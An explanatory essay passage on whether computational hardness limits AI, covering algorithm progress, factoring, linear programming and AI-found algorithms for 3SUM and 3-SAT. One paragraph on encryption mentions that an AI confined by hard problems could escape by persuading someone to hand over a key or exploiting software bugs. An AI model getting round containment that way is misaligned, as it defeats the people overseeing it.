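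### Faster machines and small advantages

Gwern also disputes the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents whose running times grow at the same rate may still differ in speed by a factor of thousands. He writes that optimised code and special chips can let one agent handle inputs several times larger than another can.

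He is right about polynomial algorithms, but the argument he is attacking is about exponential problems, where even a thousandfold speedup raises the largest manageable input size by only about ten units. The same arithmetic weakens his point about acquiring more hardware. Both points do hold for the many practical inputs where heuristics scale far better than 2^n.

Extra hardware may also bring less than its raw speed suggests. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that running many AI agents in parallel finishes a batch of problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He admits that there have been few experiments.

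Gwern then denies that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards. In a race, a fraction of a second decides who wins. In his chess example, the program Komodo, rated 3358, plays Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that is treated as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This also undercuts the premise that small rewards have small long-term consequences, because an edge in each game accumulates over a match, as a better return on investment does over decades.

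Chess is a good test case because its generalised form is provably hard. Neither humans nor chess programs come near perfect play on difficult positions, yet the best programs beat every human. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, says that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as electronic computers. Robots could defeat humanity with imperfect heuristics, as long as these were better than ours.

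This reply is in some tension with the one about approximation. A rival that finds the exact optimum gains almost nothing if a tour within 0.05 percent of it is good enough, but if tiny differences decide who wins, the last fraction of a percent matters, and hardness means that gaining it can take a lot of computation. Each reply is right about some tasks. A delivery firm that is already close to the best routes has little to gain from more intelligence, whereas human chess players were so far from perfect play that computers had plenty of room to overtake them.

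Many AIs together can matter a great deal even if each one matters little, contrary to the remaining premise. Training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, but anyone with the hardware can copy a program. A billion AIs, each no better than a competent engineer, would transform the economy even without solving larger instances of any problem.

### Encryption and Optiland

Encryption is the clearest case in which hardness does limit what a machine can do. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all. One ten times faster would need about a trillion years, and the user could cancel that gain by adding four bits to the key. An approximate answer is useless, because an almost correct key produces gibberish. Keys are also chosen at random, so the attacker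 can't count on an easy instance.

Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world that gets most of the benefits of P = NP while encryption stays secure. Computers there can find good schedules, designs and protein structures, but they can't read other people's messages. If P equalled NP, nearly all the encryption in use would have a polynomial-time attack, because a computer that can quickly check a guessed key could also quickly find the right one. Optiland is possible because the useful problem instances have structure that a heuristic can exploit, while cryptographers work hard to leave no such structure in the problems an attacker must solve to break encryption.

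SAT solvers and AlphaFold 2 suggest that we are moving in this direction, but nobody has proved that encryption will hold. Encryption requires problems that are hard on randomly chosen inputs, and P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee that any exist. Individual schemes can also fail, as the hash function MD5 did. Finding two inputs with the same MD5 output was supposed to take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but human cryptographers found shortcuts, and an ordinary laptop can now produce such a pair in seconds. An AI much better at mathematics might find similar shortcuts for schemes that people still trust.

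An intelligent machine might not need to solve the hard problems in its way. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted material without any mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the mail, tapping data centres' private cables and using legal orders to get keys. This is a serious difficulty for Adams, who wants to confine AI with hard problems the way cryptographers confine attackers. An AI could avoid solving the problem by persuading someone to hand over the key or by finding a bug in the software around the cipher.

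His claim that natural problems limit any AI is also too strong. His three examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. Heuristics have already worked on very large instances of the first two. For the third, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within 1 percent of the best load, or any other percentage the user chooses.

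### Proofs of optimality

Hardness also matters when someone needs to know that no better answer exists. The 85 years of processing for the Swedish tour went into proving that no other tour was shorter, rather than into finding the tour. Delivery firms can do without such proofs, but a chip designer who wants to know that no input will ever trigger a certain fault can't, because a heuristic search can miss an input that does.

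SAT solvers often provide these guarantees, but they can fail on tiny formulas. One family of formulas states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no hole shared, which is obviously impossible. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the style of reasoning behind the standard solvers, needs exponentially many steps in n to show this. Solvers that handle planning problems with millions of variables can therefore get stuck on pigeon formulas with a few hundred. A program that can count pigeons and holes shows the impossibility immediately, so the difficulty in this case comes from the method. But most researchers expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof by any method.

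### Chaos and forecast horizons

Chaotic systems impose a mathematically similar limit, although it is unrelated to NP-hardness. Small errors grow by a fixed factor in each unit of time, so forecasting one unit further ahead requires initial measurements that are more precise by the same factor.

Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the Earth's position along its orbit grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres after 100 million years, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the position to within 1.5 metres would extend the forecast by 10 million years, and each further tenfold improvement in precision would add another 10 million. Weather forecasters face the same kind of limit over days. A more intelligent forecaster can use the available measurements better, but it can't recover information that nobody measured.

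Gwern's reply about changing the problem partly applies to chaotic systems too. He quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so a controller may need very little energy. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet on a small amount of leftover fuel. But a controller still has to keep measuring and correcting, and to predict the effect of each push far enough ahead to choose the right one, which is feasible for a spacecraft but much harder for the weather.

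### What this means for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This requires each machine to design a better one, but not the best possible one, so the argument could hold even if finding the best design is NP-hard.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Companies now train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, using a method that repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that reduces the error. The method has no general guarantee of finding the best network, but it finds very good ones. Existing AI systems therefore show that NP-hardness does not prevent useful progress in designing intelligence.

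Yampolskiy's reason for thinking that self-improvement is NP-complete has the same weakness. He cites Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's results on simple versions of the problem of deciding what to think about. In one version, finding the best way to divide thinking time among several tasks is NP-complete. But a researcher who divides her time sensibly can still get better at research without ever finding the best division.

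He also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the program's own computation, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But this only shows that what a program can eventually solve is a poor measure of intelligence, because it ignores time. Levin's universal search can eventually match any program on problems with checkable answers, yet nobody would call it intelligent. A program that takes a year to rewrite itself and then solves in a minute what used to take a century has improved, even if it could always have solved the same problems given enough time.

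Complexity theory counts against the more extravagant pictures of superintelligence, in which a machine works out everything in advance by reasoning alone. If the exact equations for a new material are intractable and the approximations are unreliable, the machine has to make the material and test it, as a human chemist would. It may choose its experiments much better than the chemist, but it still has to wait for the results.

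How fast machine intelligence grows therefore depends on how quickly AI research gets harder in practice, which can't be determined from a complexity class. Naam's more recent case against an explosion, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), relies on data about AI research. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and better data could change the estimate.

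## What faster computers and better algorithms have bought in the past

Complexity theory leaves open how much better most useful algorithms could get, but past improvements give a rough idea of what to expect from new algorithms and faster computers.

### How often algorithms improve

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that the council's evidence came from a single example, software for linear programming. They set out to measure progress across computer science.

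Sherry and Thompson took 57 textbooks from 11 fields, such as cryptography and robotics, with one book per field for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. If a textbook discussed a problem and at least one research paper had addressed it, they treated the algorithms for that problem as a family. They traced the history of the resulting 113 families through more than 1,137 papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it always gave an exact answer and had a better growth rate in the worst case.

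The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and nearly half hardly improved at all. But 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. A footnote gives the share that moved from exponential to polynomial time as 7 percent, but it is unclear whether this means 7 percent of all families. About 31 percent of families started with an exponential algorithm or worse, so between a quarter and a half of those seem to have moved to polynomial time.

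Matrix chain multiplication is one family that did. Multiplying a row of matrices (tables of numbers) gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is multiplied first, but the amount of arithmetic can differ enormously. The task is to find the order that needs the least arithmetic, and for 30 matrices there are about 10¹⁵ possible orders. A better algorithm finds the best order for every stretch of two neighbouring matrices, then every stretch of three, and so on, and stores the answers. For a longer stretch, it only has to compare the places where the last multiplication could split the stretch in two, because it has already stored the best answer for each part. For 30 matrices, it considers 4,495 splits in total.

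Leaps like this one are a poor guide to the chances of a similar leap for 3-SAT. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, and the first person to look harder may find something much better, but researchers have been looking hard at 3-SAT for more than fifty years.

To compare algorithms with hardware, Sherry and Thompson calculated how many times fewer steps each family's best algorithm takes than its first one, and converted this into an average yearly gain. Their yardstick for hardware was a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017. The result depends heavily on the size of the problem:

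| Problem size | Yearly gain of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

At 15 percent a year, a tenfold gain takes about 16 years. The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion. Gains also arrived more unevenly than these averages suggest. For example, the maximum subarray problem is to find the consecutive stretch of a list with the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, the growth rate of the best algorithm's running time fell from n³ to n² to n log n to n, a trillionfold gain on a list of a million numbers. The growth rate can't fall any further, because any algorithm has to read the whole list.

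Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for the 65 percent of families where they could, and found almost no increase in the constant factor as growth rates improved. A much larger constant factor would have made these figures misleading. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, because its best algorithms on paper have such large constants that nobody uses them.

The study probably understates progress in another way. It gives no credit for replacing one exponential algorithm with a faster one, as happened with Subset Sum, because both are too slow to be practical at a problem size of a thousand or more. The study also leaves out approximate methods and heuristics, which produced the gains in SAT solvers and AlphaFold 2.

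### Factoring and the RSA-129 challenge

Better algorithms have greatly slowed the growth in the number of steps needed to factor larger numbers, but not to polynomial time. Trial division tries every possible divisor up to the square root. For a number with d digits, this takes up to about 10^(d/2) steps, so a machine ten times faster can handle only two more digits in the same time.

Modern methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. Maurice Kraitchik had this idea in the 1920s, and Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, illustrates it with 2041:

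43² = 2041 − 192
45² = 2041 − 16
46² = 2041 + 75

The product of −192, −16 and 75 is 230,400, which is 480². So (43 × 45 × 46)² and 480² leave the same remainder when divided by 2041. Since 43 × 45 × 46 itself leaves a remainder of 1247, 2041 divides 1247² − 480², which equals (1247 − 480) × (1247 + 480). Euclid's algorithm quickly finds that the largest common divisor of 2041 and 1247 − 480 is 13, which gives 2041 = 13 × 157. If a pair of squares gives only a trivial divisor, the factoring algorithm tries another pair.

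For large numbers, the hard part is finding differences that multiply to a square. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison worked out a systematic way to do this. Their program kept only differences whose prime factors were all small and recorded whether each prime appeared an odd or even number of times. They then used linear algebra to find a set in which every prime appeared an even number of times overall. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates this first subexponential factoring method to 1975.

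The program still wasted most of its time testing differences that had a large prime factor. In 1981 Carl Pomerance realised that the differences divisible by a given prime occur at regular intervals, so a program can go straight to them and skip the rest. This became the quadratic sieve, which doubled the length of the numbers people could factor. The number field sieve grew out of a 1988 proposal by John Pollard. It uses a larger number system to make the numbers it tests much smaller, and smaller numbers are more likely to have only small prime factors.

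The table below applies the usual formulas for these methods to numbers of two lengths. The last column shows how many more digits a machine ten times faster could handle in the same time, starting from a 129-digit number.

| Method | Steps for 129 digits | Steps for 300 digits | Extra digits from a machine 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 10⁶⁴ | 10¹⁵⁰ | 2 |
| Continued fractions (Brillhart and Morrison) | 10²⁵ | 10⁴¹ | 9 |
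| Quadratic sieve | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁹ | 13 |
| Number field sieve | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ | 17 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The formulas for the last three methods rest on plausible but unproved assumptions and leave out terms that matter at practical sizes. Still, the last column shows that each better method also made faster hardware more useful.

The best-known test of these methods was RSA-129, a 129-digit number that the inventors of the RSA encryption scheme published in *Scientific American* in 1977. They offered $100 to anyone who could read a message they had encrypted with it, which required factoring the number. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years on an imaginary machine that could multiply such numbers a billion times per second.

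About 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 computers collected most of the data for the quadratic sieve in less than 220 days, and a supercomputer finished the computation in April 1994. Atkins, Graff and colleagues took the title of their paper on the project, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, from the message.

The paper separates the gain from better methods from the gain from better machines. Rivest's imaginary machine was far faster than any real computer of 1994. A newer method running on that machine would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted a zero, which would reduce the ratio to 24 quadrillion. Either way, no foreseeable hardware could have made up the difference. A 1977 forecast based only on the growth of computing power would have been badly wrong about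 when RSA-129 would be factored.

### Linear programming

A linear program asks for the largest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Airlines use such programs to schedule crews, and factories use them to plan production. Here is a small one, in which x, y and z can't be negative:

maximise 100x + 10y + z
subject to x ≤ 1, 20x + y ≤ 100 and 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000

The points that satisfy the limits form a distorted cube, and the best point is always at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighboring corner is better. His original rule picks the variable that raises the sum fastest per unit. Starting from zero, the method increases x first and visits all eight corners, reaching the best one, at z = 10,000, last. If it had increased z first, it would have got there in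 one step.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the simplex method can take 2^n − 1 steps to solve a linear programming problem with n variables. At a thousand steps per second, a problem with 70 variables could take nearly 40 billion years. Yet people routinely use the method on problems with tens of thousands of variables.

Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method in 1979. It surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and tests the centre. If the centre violates a limit, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With many variables, each new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller than the last, and with a thousand it takes about 1,400 steps to halve the volume. So although the ellipsoid method has a far better worst case than simplex, it is usually much slower in practice. In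 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published another polynomial-time method, which moves through the interior of the region instead of along its edges. Later methods based on it are fast in practice too.

The simplex method stayed in use partly because its bad cases are so rare. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that a version of it takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the numbers in any problem. The simplex method is also good at reusing earlier solutions. If an airline cancels one flight, the new best schedule is usually a few corners away from the old one, so the method can start from the old schedule. This is harder to do with interior-point methods.

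Linear programming software has improved far more than people expected in the mid-1980s. According to slides by Gurobi (2022), a company that sells optimisation software, people then thought the software had gone about as far as it could and regarded an airline model with 6,711 variables as unsolvable. The 2010 report to the president describes a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

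This was one benchmark, and Sherry and Thompson are right that it is not typical, but it shows how much algorithms can improve in practice without a change in the worst case. Interior-point methods contributed to the gain, but so did better versions of simplex, whose worst case is still exponential. If an AI made similar improvements to other heavily used software, many users would care more about them than about a new theorem.

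### What more computing power did for results

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied how much results in five fields improved as computers became faster. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope gives the gain from a tenfold increase.

| Field | Measure | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Data points | Variation that computing power accounts for |
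|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Error in temperature | 0.33°F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Successful offshore exploratory wells | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In each field, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. In chess, this is because looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by a fixed factor.

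Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. The agency's computing power grew about tenfold every five and a half years, which amounts to about eight tenfold increases over the period. At 0.33°F per tenfold increase, the error should have fallen by about 2.7°F, close to the actual 2.8°F.

If the same trend continued, a machine ten times faster would reduce the error from 3.0°F to about 2.7°F, a gain that took five and a half years at the old pace. But later progress would be no faster than before. For forecasts to keep improving ten times faster, computing power would have to grow tenfold about every seven months. Halving the error would take about 35,000 times as much computing power.

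The gain in weather forecasting is small even though the models involve no exponential search. Doubling a model's resolution takes about eight times as much computation, so a machine ten times faster can make the grid only slightly more than twice as fine. A finer grid removes only some of the error, because the atmosphere is chaotic and the measurements are imperfect.

BP's computing power grew about tenfold every four years, which should have raised its drilling success rate by about 10 percentage points a year. But Thompson and colleagues estimate that without this growth, the success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year, because companies drill the easy sites first. If both estimates are right, even exponential growth in computing power didn't fully offset the decline. Both estimates are shaky, though, because the study had to drop three other oil companies for lack of usable data.

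The percentages in the last column probably overstate how much computing power contributed. It grew over the same decades as algorithms and data improved, and a straight-line fit can't separate their effects. In response, the paper points to experiments by engineers in these fields showing that more computing power helps, but those don't establish how much of the total gain it explains. In chess, the paper cites a test suggesting that a modern program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. And one of the five data points for protein folding is AlphaFold 2, which combined more computing power with a very different method.

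How small the gains look also depends on the scale. A chess program with a 242-point Elo lead should score about 80 percent against its rival. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Temperature scales are linear, so a gain of a third of a degree Fahrenheit doesn't imply similar growth, although it may be worth a lot to an electricity company.

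### People, machines and unpublished algorithms

All this evidence comes from published work on problems that people considered important. An intelligence agency may keep a better factoring method secret, and a trading firm may do the same with a better optimiser. Factoring and linear programming are also famous partly because the work on them succeeded. Sherry and Thompson's broader sample is a better guide to how often such leaps happen, but its large group of families without improvement mixes problems that nobody worked on with problems that already had the best possible algorithm.

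The pace of discovery has also fallen. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share was lower in every later decade. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, and many researchers may have moved to approximate methods. The easy ideas may also have run out, as economists have argued about research more generally. An AI could help with a shortage of researchers or ideas, but it could not improve an algorithm beyond its theoretical limit.

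People made all these discoveries, so the rate of discovery partly reflects how many people were working on each problem. AI models have now begun to find algorithms too, and they can try far more ideas than a human team can. How much this helps depends on what limited researchers before. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, suggests there may always have been plenty of decent ideas, but slow computers made most of them hard to explore. In that case, an AI with more ideas but no more computing power would soon have to wait for test results.

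The quadratic sieve supports this only in part. Pomerance came up with it by analysing running times on paper, without numerical experiments. But it became much more practical after Jim Davis, who was programming it for a Cray supercomputer, found a way to keep the numbers it tested from growing too large.

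## Faster algorithms found by AI models

AI models have been finding new algorithms since 2022. The early algorithms were faster only by a constant factor or only for particular input sizes. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported algorithms for several famous problems, including 3-SAT, whose running time grows more slowly with input size than that of earlier algorithms.

### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

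Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated multiplying small matrices as a game in which shorter methods score higher. The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also found methods for large matrices that ran 10 to 20 percent faster on particular chips.

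AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few numbers. The routines it found were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists, but only about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 numbers. They did not change how quickly sorting time grows with the length of the list.

AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that do well in automatic tests. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The scheme also works for larger matrices, because each of the 16 entries can itself be a matrix. For n-by-n matrices, it takes about n^2.793 steps, slightly fewer than Strassen's n^2.807, but the best bound on the growth rate was already lower,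 at about n^2.371. AlphaEvolve's most valuable result may have been a scheduling rule that, according to DeepMind, freed 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8 has such a triple, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The standard method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for two others that cancel it. It starts with the smallest and largest numbers and moves inwards, replacing the smaller with the next one up if the total is too small and the larger with the next one down if the total is too large. For a list of n numbers, this takes up to about n moves for each number, so about n² steps in all.

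The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of junctions in a road network. The standard method takes each of the n junctions in turn and checks, for each of the roughly n² pairs, whether going through that junction is shorter than the best route found so far. This takes about n³ steps.

For decades researchers could reduce these times only by small factors, and many came to assume the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 for whole numbers of moderate size. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it.

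The algorithm solves a third problem, into which both of these can be translated. A network has two large groups of N nodes each and a small group of D nodes between them. Given a list of pairs, each with one node from each large group, we want to know which pairs have a common neighbour in the small group. We could check the pairs one by one, or we could multiply two matrices that record the links, which gives the number of common neighbours for all N² pairs, including those that aren't on the list. Claude's algorithm starts from a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations needed only for pairs that aren't on the list. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other multiplication methods, without success.

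Earlier researchers had worked out most of these translations to show that if 3SUM or shortest paths is hard, the network problem must be hard too. The same translations now turn one new algorithm into faster algorithms for many problems, including comparing two tree-shaped structures, as biologists do with folded RNA.

The result has held up well so far. Claude checked the paper's main results in Lean, and the two human authors take full responsibility for the paper. On 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm that also solves 3SUM in less than n² time. The approach extends to finding five numbers, or any other fixed odd number of them, that add up to zero.

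According to Aaronson, Anthropic offered Alman and Vassilevska Williams compensation for writing up and announcing a digested version of the 3SUM result. A day after the 3SUM paper, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results without preparing them for readers in this way. A lecture abstract reproduced in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) calls OpenAI's write-ups not especially readable for human mathematicians.

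In practice the gains are tiny. For a network with a million junctions, n³ divided by n^2.9995 is 1.007, so the new algorithm would save about 0.7 percent of the running time if each step took as long as before. The gain for a million numbers in 3SUM is about 1.1 percent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomised shortest-paths algorithm that takes about n^2.998 steps, which would save 2.7 percent. These published bounds leave out the constant factor, and even a small overhead would cancel the gain. The n^2.9995 algorithm would halve the time only on a network with about 10⁶⁰² junctions or more.

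At realistic sizes, the new algorithm has a smaller theoretical saving than one Ryan Williams gave in a 2018 paper. His algorithm saves a factor of about 2^(√log n), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the factor is about 22 for a million junctions, and the new saving, n^0.0005, overtakes it only when n has about four million binary digits. The new saving is eventually larger because any fixed power of n outgrows 2^(√log n).

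### How the 3-SAT algorithm works

On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. Both proofs date from 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Paturi, said the coincidence was a complete shock.

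OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables, which also tells us whether there are any. It takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, multiplied by a polynomial, where the O stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. If the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of n, the bound improves to 2^O(n/√log n). In both cases the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for every c above zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH.

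*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper, which gives a slightly weaker bound. The method first expresses the number of satisfying assignments as a sum of products. For each assignment, a condition scores 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of these scores is 1 if the assignment satisfies every condition and 0 otherwise, so adding the products over all assignments gives the count.

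Counting is much easier if the formula splits into independent parts. Suppose 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no condition involves variables from both groups. We can then count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the two counts, which takes about 2 × 2⁵⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split like this, because many conditions connect the groups however we divide the variables.

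OpenAI's model found a way around this by adding an extra number, T, that changes the inputs to the conditions. When T = 0, the formula is unchanged. At certain other values of T, the formula almost splits, which makes the total easier to compute. The total is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can reconstruct the polynomial from those totals and evaluate it at T = 0 to get the answer.

Dias and Lima's example has two conditions:

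(x or y) and (y or z)

It has five satisfying assignments: four with y true, and one with y false and x and z true. The two conditions share y. To remove this link, we replace y in the second condition with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The score of "a or b" is a + b − ab, which also works for numbers between 0 and 1. Adding the scores of all assignments now gives 5 − 2T.

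At T = 1 the second condition becomes "z or z", so the formula splits into two parts that can be counted separately. Three of the four assignments to x and y satisfy the first condition, and one of the two values of z satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T and its slope at T = 1 is −2, so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

The polynomial for a large formula has a high degree, so the algorithm needs several values of T and, at each one, the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. These rates take a lot of computation because the formula splits exactly at T = 1 but not at values slightly above or below it.

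The algorithm also can't cut every link between the groups at once. It lets a group affect the others through a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true. For 50 variables, this summary has 51 possible values, whereas the variables have 2⁵⁰ combinations. Fixing all the summary values makes the groups independent again, so the algorithm can go through every combination of these values and count each group separately.

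The construction has to limit the work inside each group, the number of summary combinations, and the number of rates of change. Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change. The model found a balance in which the number of groups grows roughly as √(log n)/(log log n)². If the constants in this formula were 1, the algorithm would need about 10^25,000 variables before it could use even two groups.

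This method requires each variable to appear in at most three conditions. To meet this limit, the algorithm first uses an older technique to split a formula with too many conditions into many sparser formulas. Then it replaces each variable that still appears too often with several copies and adds conditions that force the copies to be equal.

### The simpler proofs and the review

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the slightly weaker time bound in OpenAI's Lean proof is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

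Within days, two human researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, each posted a version of the argument that is easier to follow but gives a weaker bound. According to Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Kintali shows that for every ε above zero there is an algorithm that takes about 2^(εn) steps. This is enough to refute ETH, because for any constant c in the hypothesis, we can choose a smaller ε.

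In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs.

Ryan Williams, who had long doubted ETH, is helping Impagliazzo and Paturi organise the independent review. In an AFP interview published in late October (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard), Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the review had reached no verdict by 7 November, and on 3 December Eurasia Review still described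 the results as claims.

Even so, the refutation is very probably correct. Two companies' models reached it separately, a version of the argument has been verified in Lean, and several specialists have written their own proofs. Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity, had not checked OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH is false. The review matters more for the exact bounds, because the Lean proof does not cover the best bound.

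### When would the new algorithm be faster?

Suppose, generously, that the new algorithm took exactly e^(n/√ln n) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best earlier methods for 3-SAT take about 1.307^n steps, or e^(0.268n). The new algorithm would be faster once 1/√ln n fell below 0.268, at about 1.1 million variables. At that size both would need about 10^133,000 steps, while Lloyd's theoretical one-kilogram computer could carry out fewer than 10⁵⁹ in a year.

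For a formula with 1,000 variables, the new algorithm would take about 10¹⁶⁵ steps and the old one about 10¹¹⁶. Faster hardware would barely help, because even with a million variables, a machine ten times faster could handle only about nine more variables in the same time.

This calculation leaves out the log log n in the bound for general formulas. Including it, still with no other constants, raises the crossover from about a million variables to about 10²⁴².

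The real constants make things much worse. The table gives the sizes that different analyses derived from the proofs. Majdoddin compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods, while Dias and Lima compare the best version of OpenAI's algorithm with trying every assignment, a much easier method to beat.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Proof shows a gain only above about |
|---|---|---|---|
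| Anthropic's | As many conditions as variables | Best earlier methods | 2^33,858 conditions |
| Anthropic's, improved by Majdoddin | As many conditions as variables | Best earlier methods | 2^420 conditions |
| Anthropic's | Any 3-SAT formula | Best earlier methods | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables |
| Anthropic's, improved by Majdoddin | Any 3-SAT formula | Best earlier methods | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |
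| OpenAI's | Number of conditions at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables | Trying every assignment | 2^(1 billion) variables and conditions combined |
| OpenAI's | Random, with 4.26 conditions per variable | Trying every assignment | 2^(500 billion) variables |

Even the smallest of these numbers, 2^420, is about 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰. The figures for any 3-SAT formula are estimates.

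The method that Dias and Lima explain simply tries every assignment unless the formula has more than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables, according to a calculation by Stefan Szeider that Majdoddin cites. So although a proof can overstate how long an algorithm takes, this method is no faster than exhaustive search on smaller formulas.

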